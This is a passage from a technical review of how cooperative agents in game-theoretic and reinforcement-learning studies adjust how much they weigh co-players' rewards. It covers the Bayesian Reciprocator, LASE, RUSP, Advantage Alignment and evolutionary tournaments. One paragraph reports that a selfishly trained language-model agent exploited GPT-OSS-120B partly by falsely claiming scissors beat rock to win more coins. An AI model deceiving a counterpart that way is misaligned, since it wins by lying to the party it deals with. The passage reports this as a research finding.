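Cheng and colleagues tested the agent in a tournament against five standard strategies and 48 agents written by students in the United States and Israel. Each pair played 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the tournament 100 times. They ran a separate tournament for each version of the agent.

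| Version of the agent | Average payoff per round | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Never forgives | 5.836 | 1 |
| Forgives after 4 cooperative moves | 5.757 | 5 |
| Forgives after 3 | 5.744 | 5 |
| Forgives after 2 | 5.722 | 5 |
| Forgives after 1 | 5.689 | 6 |

The unforgiving version beat the best student agent by only 0.005 points per round, so its first place means little. The loss from forgiving is larger and more consistent, since the agent earned less the sooner it forgave. Cheng and colleagues observed that a student agent that defected early was very likely to defect again, so forgiving it was unlikely to help. They also warned that the student agents may have been a biased sample, because most of the students were young men. By the end, their agent had classified about 75% of the student agents as level 0 and only 4% as level 4.

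None of the players made mistakes, either. About 70% of the random games, or around 140 per match, have a cooperative action. A well-meaning co-player that slipped in 1% of these games would make at least one mistake in about three quarters of its matches. An agent that never forgives would therefore lose some or all of its cooperation with most such partners.

### Caring in proportion to a belief

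Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, avoid fixed trust levels by using a probability as the weight. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, maximises

U_i = R_i + Σ_j (R_j × B_ij)

where R_i is its own payoff, R_j is the payoff of each other player, and B_ij is its belief that player j has the same utility function as itself. The caring weight is therefore a number between 0 and 1 that the agent revises separately for each co-player. The definition refers to itself, because an agent of this type cares about others only so far as it believes that they care in the same conditional way.

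In most of the experiments, the agent compares its own type with a selfish type, which has a weight of 0 on everyone, and an altruistic type, which has a weight of 1 on everyone. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that a stranger is of its own type and 0.25 for each of the others. After each move, it updates these beliefs as Albarracin and colleagues' particle filter does, using the probability that each type would have made that move.

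To calculate these probabilities, the agent needs to know what the co-player believes about it. A refusal may come from a selfish player, or from a reciprocator who has concluded that the agent is selfish. But the co-player's belief depends in turn on what it thinks the agent believes, and so on without end. Other researchers cut this chain off after a few levels. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues criticise this approach as unstable and computationally demanding, because the number of models grows exponentially with the depth.

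Their solution uses the history that both players have seen. The agent works out what an outsider who had watched only those events would believe about the two players, and it assumes that the co-player reasons from the same beliefs. It therefore needs one shared set of beliefs for each pair instead of a chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs. If everyone sees everything, one set is enough for the whole group. If different players see different events, the agent may need a set for every combination of observers, up to 1,024 in a group of ten. The method also assumes that players who watched the same event saw the same thing, so it becomes unreliable if they sometimes misperceive events.

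### One refusal, worked through

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns in a game where the player whose turn it is may give up 1 point to give the other 3. Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, so his weight on Alice's payoff is his belief that she is one too. He gives when that belief is above c/b, the ratio of what he gives up to what she gains, which is 1/3 here. With an error rate of 0.05, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assign a probability of 0.95 to the move that a type would choose and 0.05 divided by the number of actions, or 0.025, to the other move.

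Alice goes first and refuses. Nothing has provoked her. An altruist would have given, and so would a reciprocator, who at a belief of 0.5 values giving at −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. Bob multiplies his starting beliefs by the probability of a refusal under each type:

- same type: 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125
- altruistic: 0.25 × 0.025 = 0.00625
- selfish: 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375

The total is 0.25625, and dividing by it gives a belief of 0.05 that Alice is of his type. Bob stops giving. (If the unintended move had the whole error probability of 0.05, his belief would be 0.09, and he would still stop.)

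Alice's refusal means something different if Bob refused first, because a reciprocator in her position would then have been right to doubt him. The table gives Bob's beliefs after Alice's first move in four situations.

| Alice's first move | Same type | Altruistic | Selfish | Bob's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, unprovoked | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | refuses |
| Gives, unprovoked | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | gives |
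| Refuses after Bob refused | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 | gives |
| Gives after Bob refused | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | refuses |

Cooperation can survive a single mistake. Suppose Alice is a reciprocator whose unprovoked refusal was an accident, and Bob refuses in return. Alice expects a reciprocator to respond this way, so her belief that Bob is one rises to 0.66. She gives on her next turn, which a selfish player would hardly ever do. Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator returns to 0.5, and he gives too. Alice's belief that Bob is a reciprocator is now 0.97, because he has both withheld help and resumed it, which an altruist or a selfish player would do only by accident.

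Past giving also softens Bob's judgment of a later refusal. If Alice gives once and then refuses without provocation, Bob's belief returns to 0.5. If she gives three times first, it stays at about 0.67 after the refusal, because a selfish player would have had to make three mistakes in a row to give that often. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to people's first impressions, since an early refusal does more damage than a late one.

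Reciprocators and altruists both give to a cooperative partner, so uninterrupted giving leaves Bob's beliefs in them at two to one, and his weight can't rise above 2/3. That weight is enough in this game, but it would not be in one where he had to give up 4 for his partner to gain 5.

The starting weight of 0.5 could also cause trouble in the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, because two agents with that weight each want to do the opposite of what the other does. This doesn't happen in the prisoner's dilemmas that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use, which they describe by a ratio of benefit to cost, as in a donation game.

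### What happens to an unconditional altruist

In the last row of the table, Alice gives even though Bob has refused her. Bob concludes that she is an altruist, and his weight on her payoff falls to 0.05, the same as after an unprovoked refusal. From then on he keeps his money while she continues to give. Alice is exploited, since she loses 1 and Bob gains 3 on each of her turns, whereas if she were selfish, neither would gain or lose anything on those turns.

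Bob can learn whether Alice is an altruist or a reciprocator without refusing her. In the groups that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated, agents that could watch everyone else identified altruists faster, because they saw altruists give to players already known to be selfish. Their agents also played games whose costs and benefits changed from one choice to the next, which can also distinguish the two types. If Bob's belief about Alice is 0.66 and an action costs 4 to give 5, Alice will take it if she is an altruist and decline it if she is a reciprocator with the same belief about him.

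Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator". Levine's players instead care most about the most altruistic co-player, because Levine's rule bases the weight on the co-player's generosity rather than its similarity to the agent. If the agent's weight were the sum of the probabilities it gives to the co-player being an altruist and being its own type, its weight on Alice in the last row would be 0.98 and it would keep giving to her. Whether this rule would survive competition depends on how it does in evolving populations, where the original rule did well.

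The agent's judgments also depend on the types it considers. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added strategies such as tit-for-tat to the competition, they added them to the agent's list of possible types too. Outside the simulation, an agent would not have a list matched to the strangers it meets, and it would have to interpret an unfamiliar co-player as the nearest type it knows.

This limits one of their stronger claims, that nobody can fake the behaviour of a Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting it. They also say that a player who only looked like a cooperator would reveal itself after a few defections. Both points hold if the stakes of any one choice are modest. But a pretender that cooperated in every small game and defected in one very large one might gain all it wanted before the agent's belief that it was a cooperator fell.

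### Paying the co-player to care

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents LASE, a learning algorithm in which an agent estimates how friendly each co-player has just been and gives that co-player a corresponding share of its own reward. The giver loses whatever the recipient gains, so the group's total reward stays the same.

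The share that agent i gives to co-player j is

g_ij = [Q(all actions) − average Q over j's possible actions] / M

Here Q is the agent's learned estimate of its own future reward, given every player's latest action. The second term is the reward the agent would have expected if it had known everyone's action except j's. To compute it, the agent predicts j's action by estimating how the game looks from j's position, then averages Q over j's possible actions, weighted by their predicted probabilities. M scales the result so that no co-player receives more than 1/(N − 1) of the reward in a group of N. If the result is negative, the gift is zero.

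Suppose an agent has one co-player and expects a future reward of 10 if the co-player cleans the river and 4 if it doesn't. The agent thinks both are equally likely, so it expects 7 on average. If the co-player cleans, the share is (10 − 7) / 6, or half of the agent's reward. If it doesn't, the share is zero.

The gift therefore depends on surprise as well as kindness. An agent that was 90% sure its co-player would clean would give it only a tenth, and one that was certain would give nothing, although the help was worth just as much. Kong and colleagues observe that the gift is largest when the agent was sure its co-player would do the worst possible thing and the co-player does the best. They also tested a version that treats all of the co-player's moves as equally likely. Agents in this version gave away more of their reward (in Cleanup, for example, 46% instead of 35%) and performed only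 slightly worse.

Giving someone a share of a reward is different from caring about them more. With two players, agent i's total after the gifts is

(1 − g_ij) × own reward + g_ji × co-player's reward

and dividing by 1 − g_ij turns this into the plain form, with a caring weight of

w_i = g_ji / (1 − g_ij)

If the shares are constant, the agent puts zero weight on its co-player's reward unless the co-player gives something back. Suppose the agent gives away a quarter of its reward and gets nothing in return. The co-player now receives a quarter of whatever the agent earns, so its weight on the agent's reward becomes 0.25. The agent's weight on the co-player's reward stays at 0, so its own aims don't change.

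Giving away reward can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish co-player. In the prisoner's dilemma that Kong and colleagues used, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 1.2. If an agent cooperates and gives its co-player more than a fifth of its own reward when the co-player cooperates, but nothing when the co-player defects, the co-player gets more by cooperating. Two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, while two ordinary learners ended up defecting.

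Kong and colleagues ran two tests with uncooperative co-players in a four-player version of Cleanup. In the first, a LASE agent played with three scripted agents: one that always cleaned, one that always collected apples and one that acted at random. The LASE agent gave more to the cleaner than to the apple collector. The collector could still eat apples produced by others' work, however, because withholding a gift doesn't block access to the apples.

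In the second test, three selfish learners trained beside a single LASE agent. A group of four selfish learners earned almost nothing, because none of them cleaned. With the LASE agent's gifts, one of the three learned to clean, and the LASE agent and the other two collected apples. When an agent trained to maximise the group's total reward took the LASE agent's place, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and got no reward. So the LASE agent did better than a selfish agent would have done in its place, and it was not exploited in the sense used in earlier sections. The two selfish learners that never cleaned also did well, without giving anything up.

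Groups of only LASE agents also divided the work unevenly. In Cleanup, one agent did all of the cleaning and got its reward from the other three as gifts. The outcome was still more equal than for agents trained on the group's total reward, with an equality score of 0.80 against 0.50. The approach works only when agents can transfer reward and the recipient learns to want it.

### Language-model agents that reflect on their orientation

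In the rules above, an agent's weight or gift follows from a formula. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, instead have a large language model reflect on how satisfied it and the other characters in a simulated school, workplace or family are. Each agent, which they call ASVO, has a personality (altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive) and eight desires that it scores from 0 to 10. At each step, the language model revises these scores in light of what has happened and estimates the same scores for the others. The program then calculates

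SVO = arctan( others' satisfaction / own satisfaction )

Satisfaction is the average gap between current and expected scores, plus a constant that keeps it positive. The agent then proposes several activities and picks the one it expects to best satisfy its own desires, provided that the resulting angle stays within the range for its personality. When the angle leaves that range, the program rewrites the instructions to the language model to bring the angle back.

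The angle changes from step to step, but it describes how satisfied everyone is, and the agent doesn't use it to weight anyone's reward. It works much like the target angle that McKee and colleagues introduced in 2020. If a greedy co-player becomes very satisfied at the agent's expense, the agent's angle rises towards the altruistic end, even though the agent hasn't become kinder. The program would then push the agent back towards looking after itself. This may protect the agent to some extent, but the allowed range is the same with a greedy co-player as with a generous one, so the agent's orientation counts as fixed under the test for adaptive weights.

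Lin and colleagues used four language models both to run the agents and to score how natural and human-like their behaviour was. ASVO scored higher on average than four earlier designs in all three settings. In the workplace, for example, it scored 4.82 for naturalness, compared with 3.54 for the best earlier design. The angles stayed within their ranges. Among altruistic agents, the share of cooperative actions was 0.15 in a shared dormitory and 0.56 in a class election. Prosocial agents cooperated more than altruistic ones in the dormitory, with a share of 0.22. All the agents in each simulation used for these cooperation comparisons had the same personality. Lin and colleagues did not test whether an altruistic agent would stop helping someone who took advantage of it.

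### When two agents adapt to each other

If both players adapt, each one's weight depends on the other's, which depends on the first. Levine avoids this loop because a player's weight depends on the co-player's fixed coefficient a, and not on the co-player's current weight. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues resolve it through shared beliefs. A simple rule shows what happens if an agent responds directly to the co-player's current weight:

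w = 0.3 + 0.5 × the co-player's estimated weight

This example assumes perfect estimates and a donation game with c = 2 and b = 5, where an agent gives when its weight is above 0.4. Two agents with this rule settle where w = 0.3 + 0.5w, which is 0.6. If both start at 0, their weights rise to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, halving the distance to 0.6 at each step, and they end up giving to each other. A selfish co-player gets a weight of 0.3 and no gifts. An unconditional altruist with a weight of 1 gets 0.8, so this agent, unlike the Bayesian Reciprocator, gives to it.

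More generally, two agents that follow the rule w = m + s × estimate settle at a weight of m / (1 − s) if s is below 1. They give to each other and refuse selfish players when c/b is between m and m / (1 − s), or between 0.3 and 0.6 with these numbers. If c/b is lower, they also give to selfish players, and if it is higher, they don't give even to each other. If s were 1, their weights would grow by 0.3 at every step without limit.

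Two agents with different rules can settle on opposite sides of the threshold. If the co-player's rule is w = 0.1 + 0.5 × estimate, the first agent's weight settles at 0.47 and the co-player's at 0.33. The first agent therefore gives and the co-player doesn't, even though each responds to the other's care and both estimates are correct.

In practice, agents see moves and have to infer the weights. Suppose that each agent looks only at the co-player's last move and reads "give" as a weight of 0.6 and "keep" as a weight of 0. After a gift, its own weight is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and it gives. After a refusal, its weight is 0.3, and it keeps. It has become a tit-for-tat player, and one mistake is enough to start an endless alternation:

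| Round | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives | gives |
| 2 | keeps (by mistake) | gives |
| 3 | gives | keeps |
| 4 | keeps | gives |
| 5 | gives | keeps |

Each agent now gives in one round and receives in the next, averaging 1.5 per round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the pattern, and that mistake may leave both agents refusing each other permanently.

The agents mistakenly treat every refusal as selfish, but no interpretation of a single move works for both selfish and reciprocating co-players. A reciprocating co-player that refuses in retaliation has a weight of 0.3 at that moment. However, if an agent inferred a weight of 0.3 from every "keep", it would set its own weight to 0.45 and go on giving to a selfish player forever.

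The agent does better if it changes its estimate more slowly. Suppose it moves the estimate only halfway towards each new reading, starting from 0.6 and still reading "keep" as 0. After one refusal, the estimate is 0.3 and the agent's weight is 0.45, so it continues to give and a mistaken refusal does no further damage. After a second refusal, the estimate is 0.15 and the weight is 0.375, so it stops. A selfish co-player therefore gets two gifts from the agent instead of one.

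## Conditional caring that emerges from training

Most of the rules in the previous section use a formula chosen by a designer to determine how an agent's beliefs about a co-player affect its treatment of that co-player. Training can produce conditional cooperation without such a formula, but ordinary training doesn't. Two selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting on each other, and neither ever meets a partner whose cooperation depends on its own. The methods below change what agents experience or what rewards they learn from, so that agents benefit from responding to a co-player.

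### Redrawing the weights every episode

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) starts with a thought experiment in which a learner faces tit-for-tat half the time and an unconditional defector the other half. The learner would have to find out which one it had met, so it would learn to follow its partner's lead. Selfish learners don't give each other this variety because they all converge on defection. Baker's method, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), creates it by changing how much the agents care about each other between episodes and partly hiding the change from them.

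At the start of each episode, the program does three things:

1. It divides the agents into groups, picking with equal probability among the possible combinations of group sizes. A group can consist of a single agent.
2. It fills in a table T of reward shares. Agents in different groups get a share of 0 in each other's rewards. Within a group, the program draws every share between 0 and 1, including an agent's share in its own reward, then rescales each row to sum to 1.
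3. It gives each agent a private copy of the table with random noise added. The amount of noise ranges from 0 to a maximum, σ_max, and the program draws it separately for each agent and each entry. Agents see how noisy each entry is, but not its true value.

If row i of the matrix T holds the shares in agent i's objective, the agent's caring weight for agent j is T_ij / T_ii. With two agents, both weights are 0 in half of the episodes. In the other half, each agent has its own random weight, which is as likely to be above 1 as below it. Madhushani and colleagues also trained an agent among partners with varied weights, but each of those partners kept the same weight throughout.

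Because the agents take the table as an input, Baker can test them with all sharing removed. Each agent then sees, without noise, that it receives only its own reward. This is the original selfish game, which is one of the cases training covers.

### Why hidden weights reward reacting

Baker hypothesizes that an agent that can't see whether a co-player is a friend has to judge by how the co-player behaves. A simplified case shows how this could lead to copying. Baker's prisoner's dilemma pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a player gets 4 for defecting alone and −2 for cooperating alone. This is a donation game with c = 2 and b = 4, so cooperating is worthwhile in a single round when w is above 1/2.

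Suppose that one agent's copy of the table is too noisy to be useful, while its co-player sees everything and gives whenever its own weight is above 1/2. An ungrouped co-player never gives, and a grouped one gives three quarters of the time. The first agent can then reason as follows:

| What the co-player did | Chance that the two are grouped | Agent's expected share in the co-player's reward | Expected value of giving |
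|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Gave | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Refused | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.4 |

The agent gives after a gift and refuses after a refusal simply by maximising its expected reward, because its co-player's behaviour gives it information about its own objective.

Such a partner, like tit-for-tat, gives well-informed selfish agents a reason to cooperate, and to stop if the partner doesn't respond. This is probably why the conditional behaviour persists when Baker removes the reward sharing. In those tests the agent's caring weight is 0 towards everyone, so RUSP produces conditional behaviour even though the weight itself isn't conditional.

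### RUSP against defectors and cooperators

Baker trained pairs of agents on this game ten times for each setting. Training episodes had a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round, and test episodes lasted exactly ten rounds. The agents saw both players' last moves and the number of the current round, but not when the episode would end.

Selfish learners converged on mutual defection, while RUSP agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. Baker also paired the trained agents with a fixed policy that always defected and another that always cooperated. The RUSP agents defected more often against the defector than against the cooperator, so their cooperation depended on their partner's behavior. This difference was less stable without noise.

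To test whether the varied shares mattered, Baker changed how the program drew them, from evenly spread between 0 and 1 to almost all close to 1. In the second case, grouped agents share rewards almost equally. An agent counted as reciprocal if it defected at least once more against the defector than against the cooperator, a lenient standard over ten rounds. Reciprocity emerged faster with more varied shares and more noise. With nearly equal sharing and no noise, it never emerged. In that case agents know from the start whether they are grouped, so they can always give if they are and always refuse if they aren't, without needing to learn anything from a co-player's behaviour.

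The noise also has to differ between agents. When both saw the same noisy table, they learned to defect on everyone. When they saw different copies with equal amounts of noise, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with the defector too. Only agents whose noise levels also differed became strongly reciprocal. Baker also replaced each agent with an earlier version of itself 10% of the time during training, which made reciprocity much more stable.

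In a three-player version, two players at a time faced each other while the third watched. Baker kept a trained agent out until the last round, then paired it with a fixed defector or cooperator that it had only observed. The agent usually cooperated with the cooperator and defected against the defector, whereas selfish learners and RUSP agents trained without noise did not. The agents were less reliable at distinguishing a defector from a partner they had already cooperated with. They cooperated at most 60% more with the partner, and only in some runs.

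Conditional cooperation can also harm an outsider. In a survival game called Oasis, three agents compete for food that can support only two. With enough noise in training, two agents teamed up to keep the third from the food, and the third suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. In Cleanup and Harvest, noise made no difference, and randomly varied sharing that the agents could see clearly was enough to produce cooperation. Baker did not report tests against fixed defectors in either game.

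### Matching a co-player's niceness

Instead of varying the agents' weights, Eccles and colleagues reward some agents for being as nice as their co-player. They train two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" learn from their own reward alone, while "imitators" also lose reward when their niceness differs from an innovator's:

extra reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

To measure the innovator's niceness, the imitator learns to predict its own future reward, once from the innovator's situation alone and once from the situation and the innovator's action together. The difference between the two predictions is how much that action helped or hurt the imitator. The innovator's niceness is a running total of these differences, with older actions counting less. The imitator applies the same predictions to its own actions to score its own niceness. This works only if both players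 have the same actions and rewards.

The imitator has no explicit caring weight, but the penalty has a similar effect. Raising its own niceness by a small amount changes the extra reward by

2 × (innovator's niceness − imitator's niceness)

for each unit. Since niceness is measured in the other player's future reward, this acts as a weight on the innovator's reward. It is positive while the innovator has been nicer, zero when they are even and negative when the imitator has been nicer. A negative value gives the imitator a reason to become less helpful.

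In Coins, the learned measure scored taking a coin of the other player's colour at −0.35 on average and everything else near zero. Pairs of one innovator and one imitator earned more than two selfish learners, but did worse than Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which switches between a cooperative policy and a selfish one that it learned in advance. Eccles and colleagues suggest that the sharp switch gives the other player a clearer signal.

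In five-player Cleanup, one innovator trained with four imitators. It learned to clean the river, and the imitators joined in. The researchers then removed the imitators and let copies of the innovator continue learning together. Their cleaning and total reward quickly fell. The innovator had learned to clean because the imitators matched it, and it had not come to value their reward.

These innovators are selfish learners, so the experiments show that imitators can change a selfish partner that is still learning. Eccles and colleagues did not report a test against a partner that always defects, and the learned measure could give one the wrong score. It compares each action with what the innovator usually does, so a player that always defects scores zero rather than a negative number. The imitator might still defect, because a separate penalty discourages it from actions that the innovator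 almost never takes. Eccles and colleagues also built a version that avoids the problem by using a hand-written measure, such as the number of wrong coins taken.

### Returning influence

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, make the weight easier to see. Their agent, the Reciprocator, estimates how much each player's action changes the other's expected future reward compared with that player's usual behaviour. It then keeps a balance:

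new balance = old balance + co-player's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the co-player

A positive balance means that the agent owes its co-player a favour, and a negative one that the co-player has done it more harm than it has returned. At each step, the agent receives

own reward + k × balance × agent's influence on the co-player

where k is a constant that the researchers set to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Coins. The product k × balance is a caring weight that varies with the history between the two players. It measures what the co-player has done rather than what it wants, so an accidental favour counts as much as a deliberate one.

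Suppose c = 1 and b = 3 in the donation game, and each player is expected to give half of the time. A gift then has an influence of +1.5 and a refusal −1.5. If the co-player gives and the agent refuses, the balance rises from 0 to 3, and the agent has a strong reason to give. If the agent gives and the co-player refuses, the balance falls to −3, and the agent has a reason to refuse until the balance returns to 0. But if both give from the start, the balance stays at 0, and the extra reward gives the agent no reason to keep giving.

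Zhou, Hong and Kao saw a related weakness when they trained a Reciprocator with a selfish learner. The learner began to cooperate, but as its behaviour became predictable, its measured influence shrank to nothing. The Reciprocator then followed its own reward and started defecting. The learner defected in response, and the balance brought both back to cooperation. This cycle repeated throughout training.

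In another experiment, the researchers paired several kinds of learner in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns about −1 and mutual defection about −2. The table includes Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS), which learns to steer its opponents by practising on thousands of their complete training runs. Each figure is the average reward of the agent in the row.

| Agent | Against a Reciprocator | Against a selfish learner | Against MFOS |
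|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Selfish learner | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.88 |
| MFOS | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.01 |

MFOS does slightly better than the Reciprocator when they meet, but the Reciprocator isn't exploited in the sense used here, because a selfish learner in its place would earn much less and MFOS would earn much more. The researchers tested only opponents that learn, not a fixed defector. The formulas suggest that a Reciprocator would eventually defect against one, since a perfectly predictable co-player has no measured influence and the agent's own reward is higher if it defects.

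### A weight inside the learning step

A selfish objective can itself give rise to an adaptive weight, as Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) show in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An advantage is how much better or worse a move turned out for a player, counting its expected future reward, than that player could expect beforehand. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an agent's move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces that number, at step t, with

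A_own(t) + βγ × [ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) × A_own(k) ] × A_co-player(t)

Here γ, which is below 1, makes older events count less, and β sets the strength of the extra term. This has the same form as own reward + w × other's reward, with advantages in place of rewards and

w(t) = βγ × Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) × A_own(k)

The weight is therefore a discounted sum of how well things have recently gone for the agent. If they have gone well, training makes the agent more likely to help its co-player, and if they have gone badly, more likely to harm the co-player.

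The agent is still trying to maximise only its own reward. Duque and colleagues derive the extra term by assuming that the co-player tends to choose whatever it expects to pay best:

1. The co-player made a choice at step k that turned out well for the agent.
2. What the co-player expects from that choice depends partly on how the agent behaves afterwards.
3. If the agent helps the co-player at a later step t, the earlier choice becomes more valuable to the co-player, which will then make it more often.
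4. The agent therefore gains by helping after good outcomes and, by the same reasoning, by harming after bad ones.

As an example with Baker's payoffs, suppose both players currently give half of the time, so each expects 1 per round. This example counts only immediate payoffs and one previous round, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Compared with the agent's average move, giving now changes the agent's own advantage by −1 and the co-player's by +2, so the update favours giving when 2w is above 1.

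| Previous round | Agent's advantage then | w now | Push towards giving (−1 + 2w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave | +1 | 0.81 | +0.62 |
| Agent refused, co-player gave | +3 | 2.43 | +3.86 |
| Agent gave, co-player refused | −3 | −2.43 | −5.86 |
| Both refused | −1 | −0.81 | −2.62 |

In every row, the update pushes the agent to copy the co-player's last move. An ordinary learner has w = 0, so its push is always −1 and it learns to refuse. When Duque and colleagues trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned a strategy that closely resembled tit-for-tat.

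This weight is used only during training. Calculating it requires the co-player's advantages, but the trained agent acts on what it observes and needs no information about anyone's reward. The weight depends on how well the agent is doing, regardless of the cause, so bad luck lowers it as much as bad treatment does. It can also vanish too early. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero once both players are at a Nash equilibrium, including one where both always defect.

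In a version of Coins and a game about dividing items, agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with copies of themselves and were not exploited by a policy that always defects. In the second game, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did well together but lost out to ordinary selfish learners because they never learned to retaliate. A larger test used a seven-player orchard game, where five copies of an agent played beside two exploiters. The best of ten trained Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0, and no other method scored more than 0.94.

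### The same update in language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The paper used the prisoner's dilemma and two games in which players divide items that one of them values more. In Split No-Comm, players know each other's values and submit claims. In Trust-and-Split, values are private, and players exchange messages before claiming coins. In both, players earn the most together if each item goes to whoever values it more, but each is tempted to claim everything.

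The table gives average payoffs per round against a player that claims everything. In Trust-and-Split, that player learned to do so through selfish training. The cooperator follows a fixed rule in Split No-Comm, while in Trust-and-Split it learned from the sum of both players' rewards.

| Agent | Split No-Comm: agent | Split No-Comm: defector | Trust-and-Split: agent | Trust-and-Split: defector |
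|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another defector | 82.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | 68.3 | 141.7 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

By the definition of exploitation used here, the Advantage Alignment agents were exploited only slightly. They earned 0.5 or 1.3 less than a selfish agent would have, whereas the cooperators earned 14.2 or 10 less. With copies of themselves, they earned 109.8 in Split No-Comm and 41.6 in Trust-and-Split, much more than defectors earned with their own copies. They took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperator's 102.7 in Split No-Comm.

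The researchers also froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new selfish agent against it. This is a harder test than a fixed defector, because the new agent can search for weaknesses, but the new agent learned to cooperate. A selfish agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that the researchers ran with low reasoning effort, learned to exploit that model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which would have entitled the selfish agent to more coins.

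Training was not reliable, however. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, as can happen when the extra term vanishes at mutual defection. All three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, ended in malformed text, although the researchers had not tuned the settings for it. Instructing an untrained model to play like tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

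### Weights learned for the group

Some researchers train the caring weights so that a group cooperates better, without making the weights depend on how a co-player behaves. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents RESVO, a method in which agents learn how much of their reward to share with each other. In its example with three agents, the first learns from 0.6 of its own reward plus 0.2 of each of the others', a caring weight of 1/3 towards each. These shares also define the agent's role, and training encourages agents with different roles to behave differently. In Cleanup, apple pickers can share their reward with a cleaner, as LASE agents did.

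Here too, an agent's weight on a co-player's reward comes from what that co-player shares with it. If the agents could update the shares, they would give no weight to the reward of an outsider that shares nothing. But in Cleanup, that alone wouldn't stop the outsider from eating the apples. The agents would have to learn to stop cleaning or to keep the outsider away from the apples, and they have little chance to learn that in a group where everyone is learning to share. Li and colleagues designed the shares to produce a division of labour, and a cleaner that depends on others for its reward may be more vulnerable to a selfish newcomer than an agent that does every job.

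Agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards lost to selfish players in the item-dividing games above. This is the closest evidence on how learned shares would fare, but it is indirect because that objective fixes w at 1. The results show that training a group to earn more together doesn't teach its members to withdraw help from someone who gives nothing back.

DRIVE, a recent method from Altmann, Phan and colleagues' *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), adjusts its incentives in every round, but it also depends on everyone taking part. An agent that did at least as well as expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the one it received, and both agents adjust the reward that they learn from. Suppose that a lone defector earns 0 and its victim earns −3, which is also the victim's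 average. The victim replies with −3, so the defector learns from a reward of −3 and the victim from a reward of 0. This effectively swaps their rewards and removes the defector's advantage. Altmann and colleagues prove that the incentives continue to favour cooperation when the game's rewards shift or change scale. Such changes can disrupt methods with fixed penalties.

An outsider doesn't have to learn from the adjusted reward, though. If it sends its reward and ignores the reply, it keeps its gain and has no reason to stop defecting. The victim still replaces its −3 with 0, so it learns that being exploited is better than mutual defection, which gives −2. If the outsider sends nothing, the victim learns from its real reward and will probably come to defect, as an ordinary selfish learner would.

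## Fixed and adaptive weights in evolving populations

Training changes how an agent behaves but doesn't determine how many agents of that kind there will be. In an evolving population, a caring weight spreads only if it raises the material payoff of the agents that have it.

The Moran process is a common way to simulate an evolving population. At each step, one randomly chosen player copies the type of another, and players with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. Occasionally the player switches to a random type instead, which is a mutation. Over many steps, the process settles into a steady state, in which each type has a fixed average share of the population. A type is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone has that type, a rare newcomer of any other type does worse.

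Agents that care about others do badly when strangers meet once and can't see each other's weights. In a donation game where an agent can give up c = 1 to provide the other player b = 5, an agent whose weight is high enough to make it give receives as much as one that never gives, so it ends up 1 behind per encounter. Caring can survive only if it changes how others treat the agent or whom the agent meets.

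Fixed weights also do poorly in repeated play. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, ran a tournament among seven types of agent. Six had a fixed weight of 1, 0 or −1. For each weight, one type assumed that the co-player chose at random, and the other inferred the co-player's weight and used it to predict the next move. The seventh type was tit-for-tat. Each pair played 100 rounds. The types started with equal shares of the population, which then grew or shrank according to their payoffs. In prisoner's dilemmas whose payoffs changed every round, both types with a weight of 1 died out quickly and tit-for-tat came to dominate.

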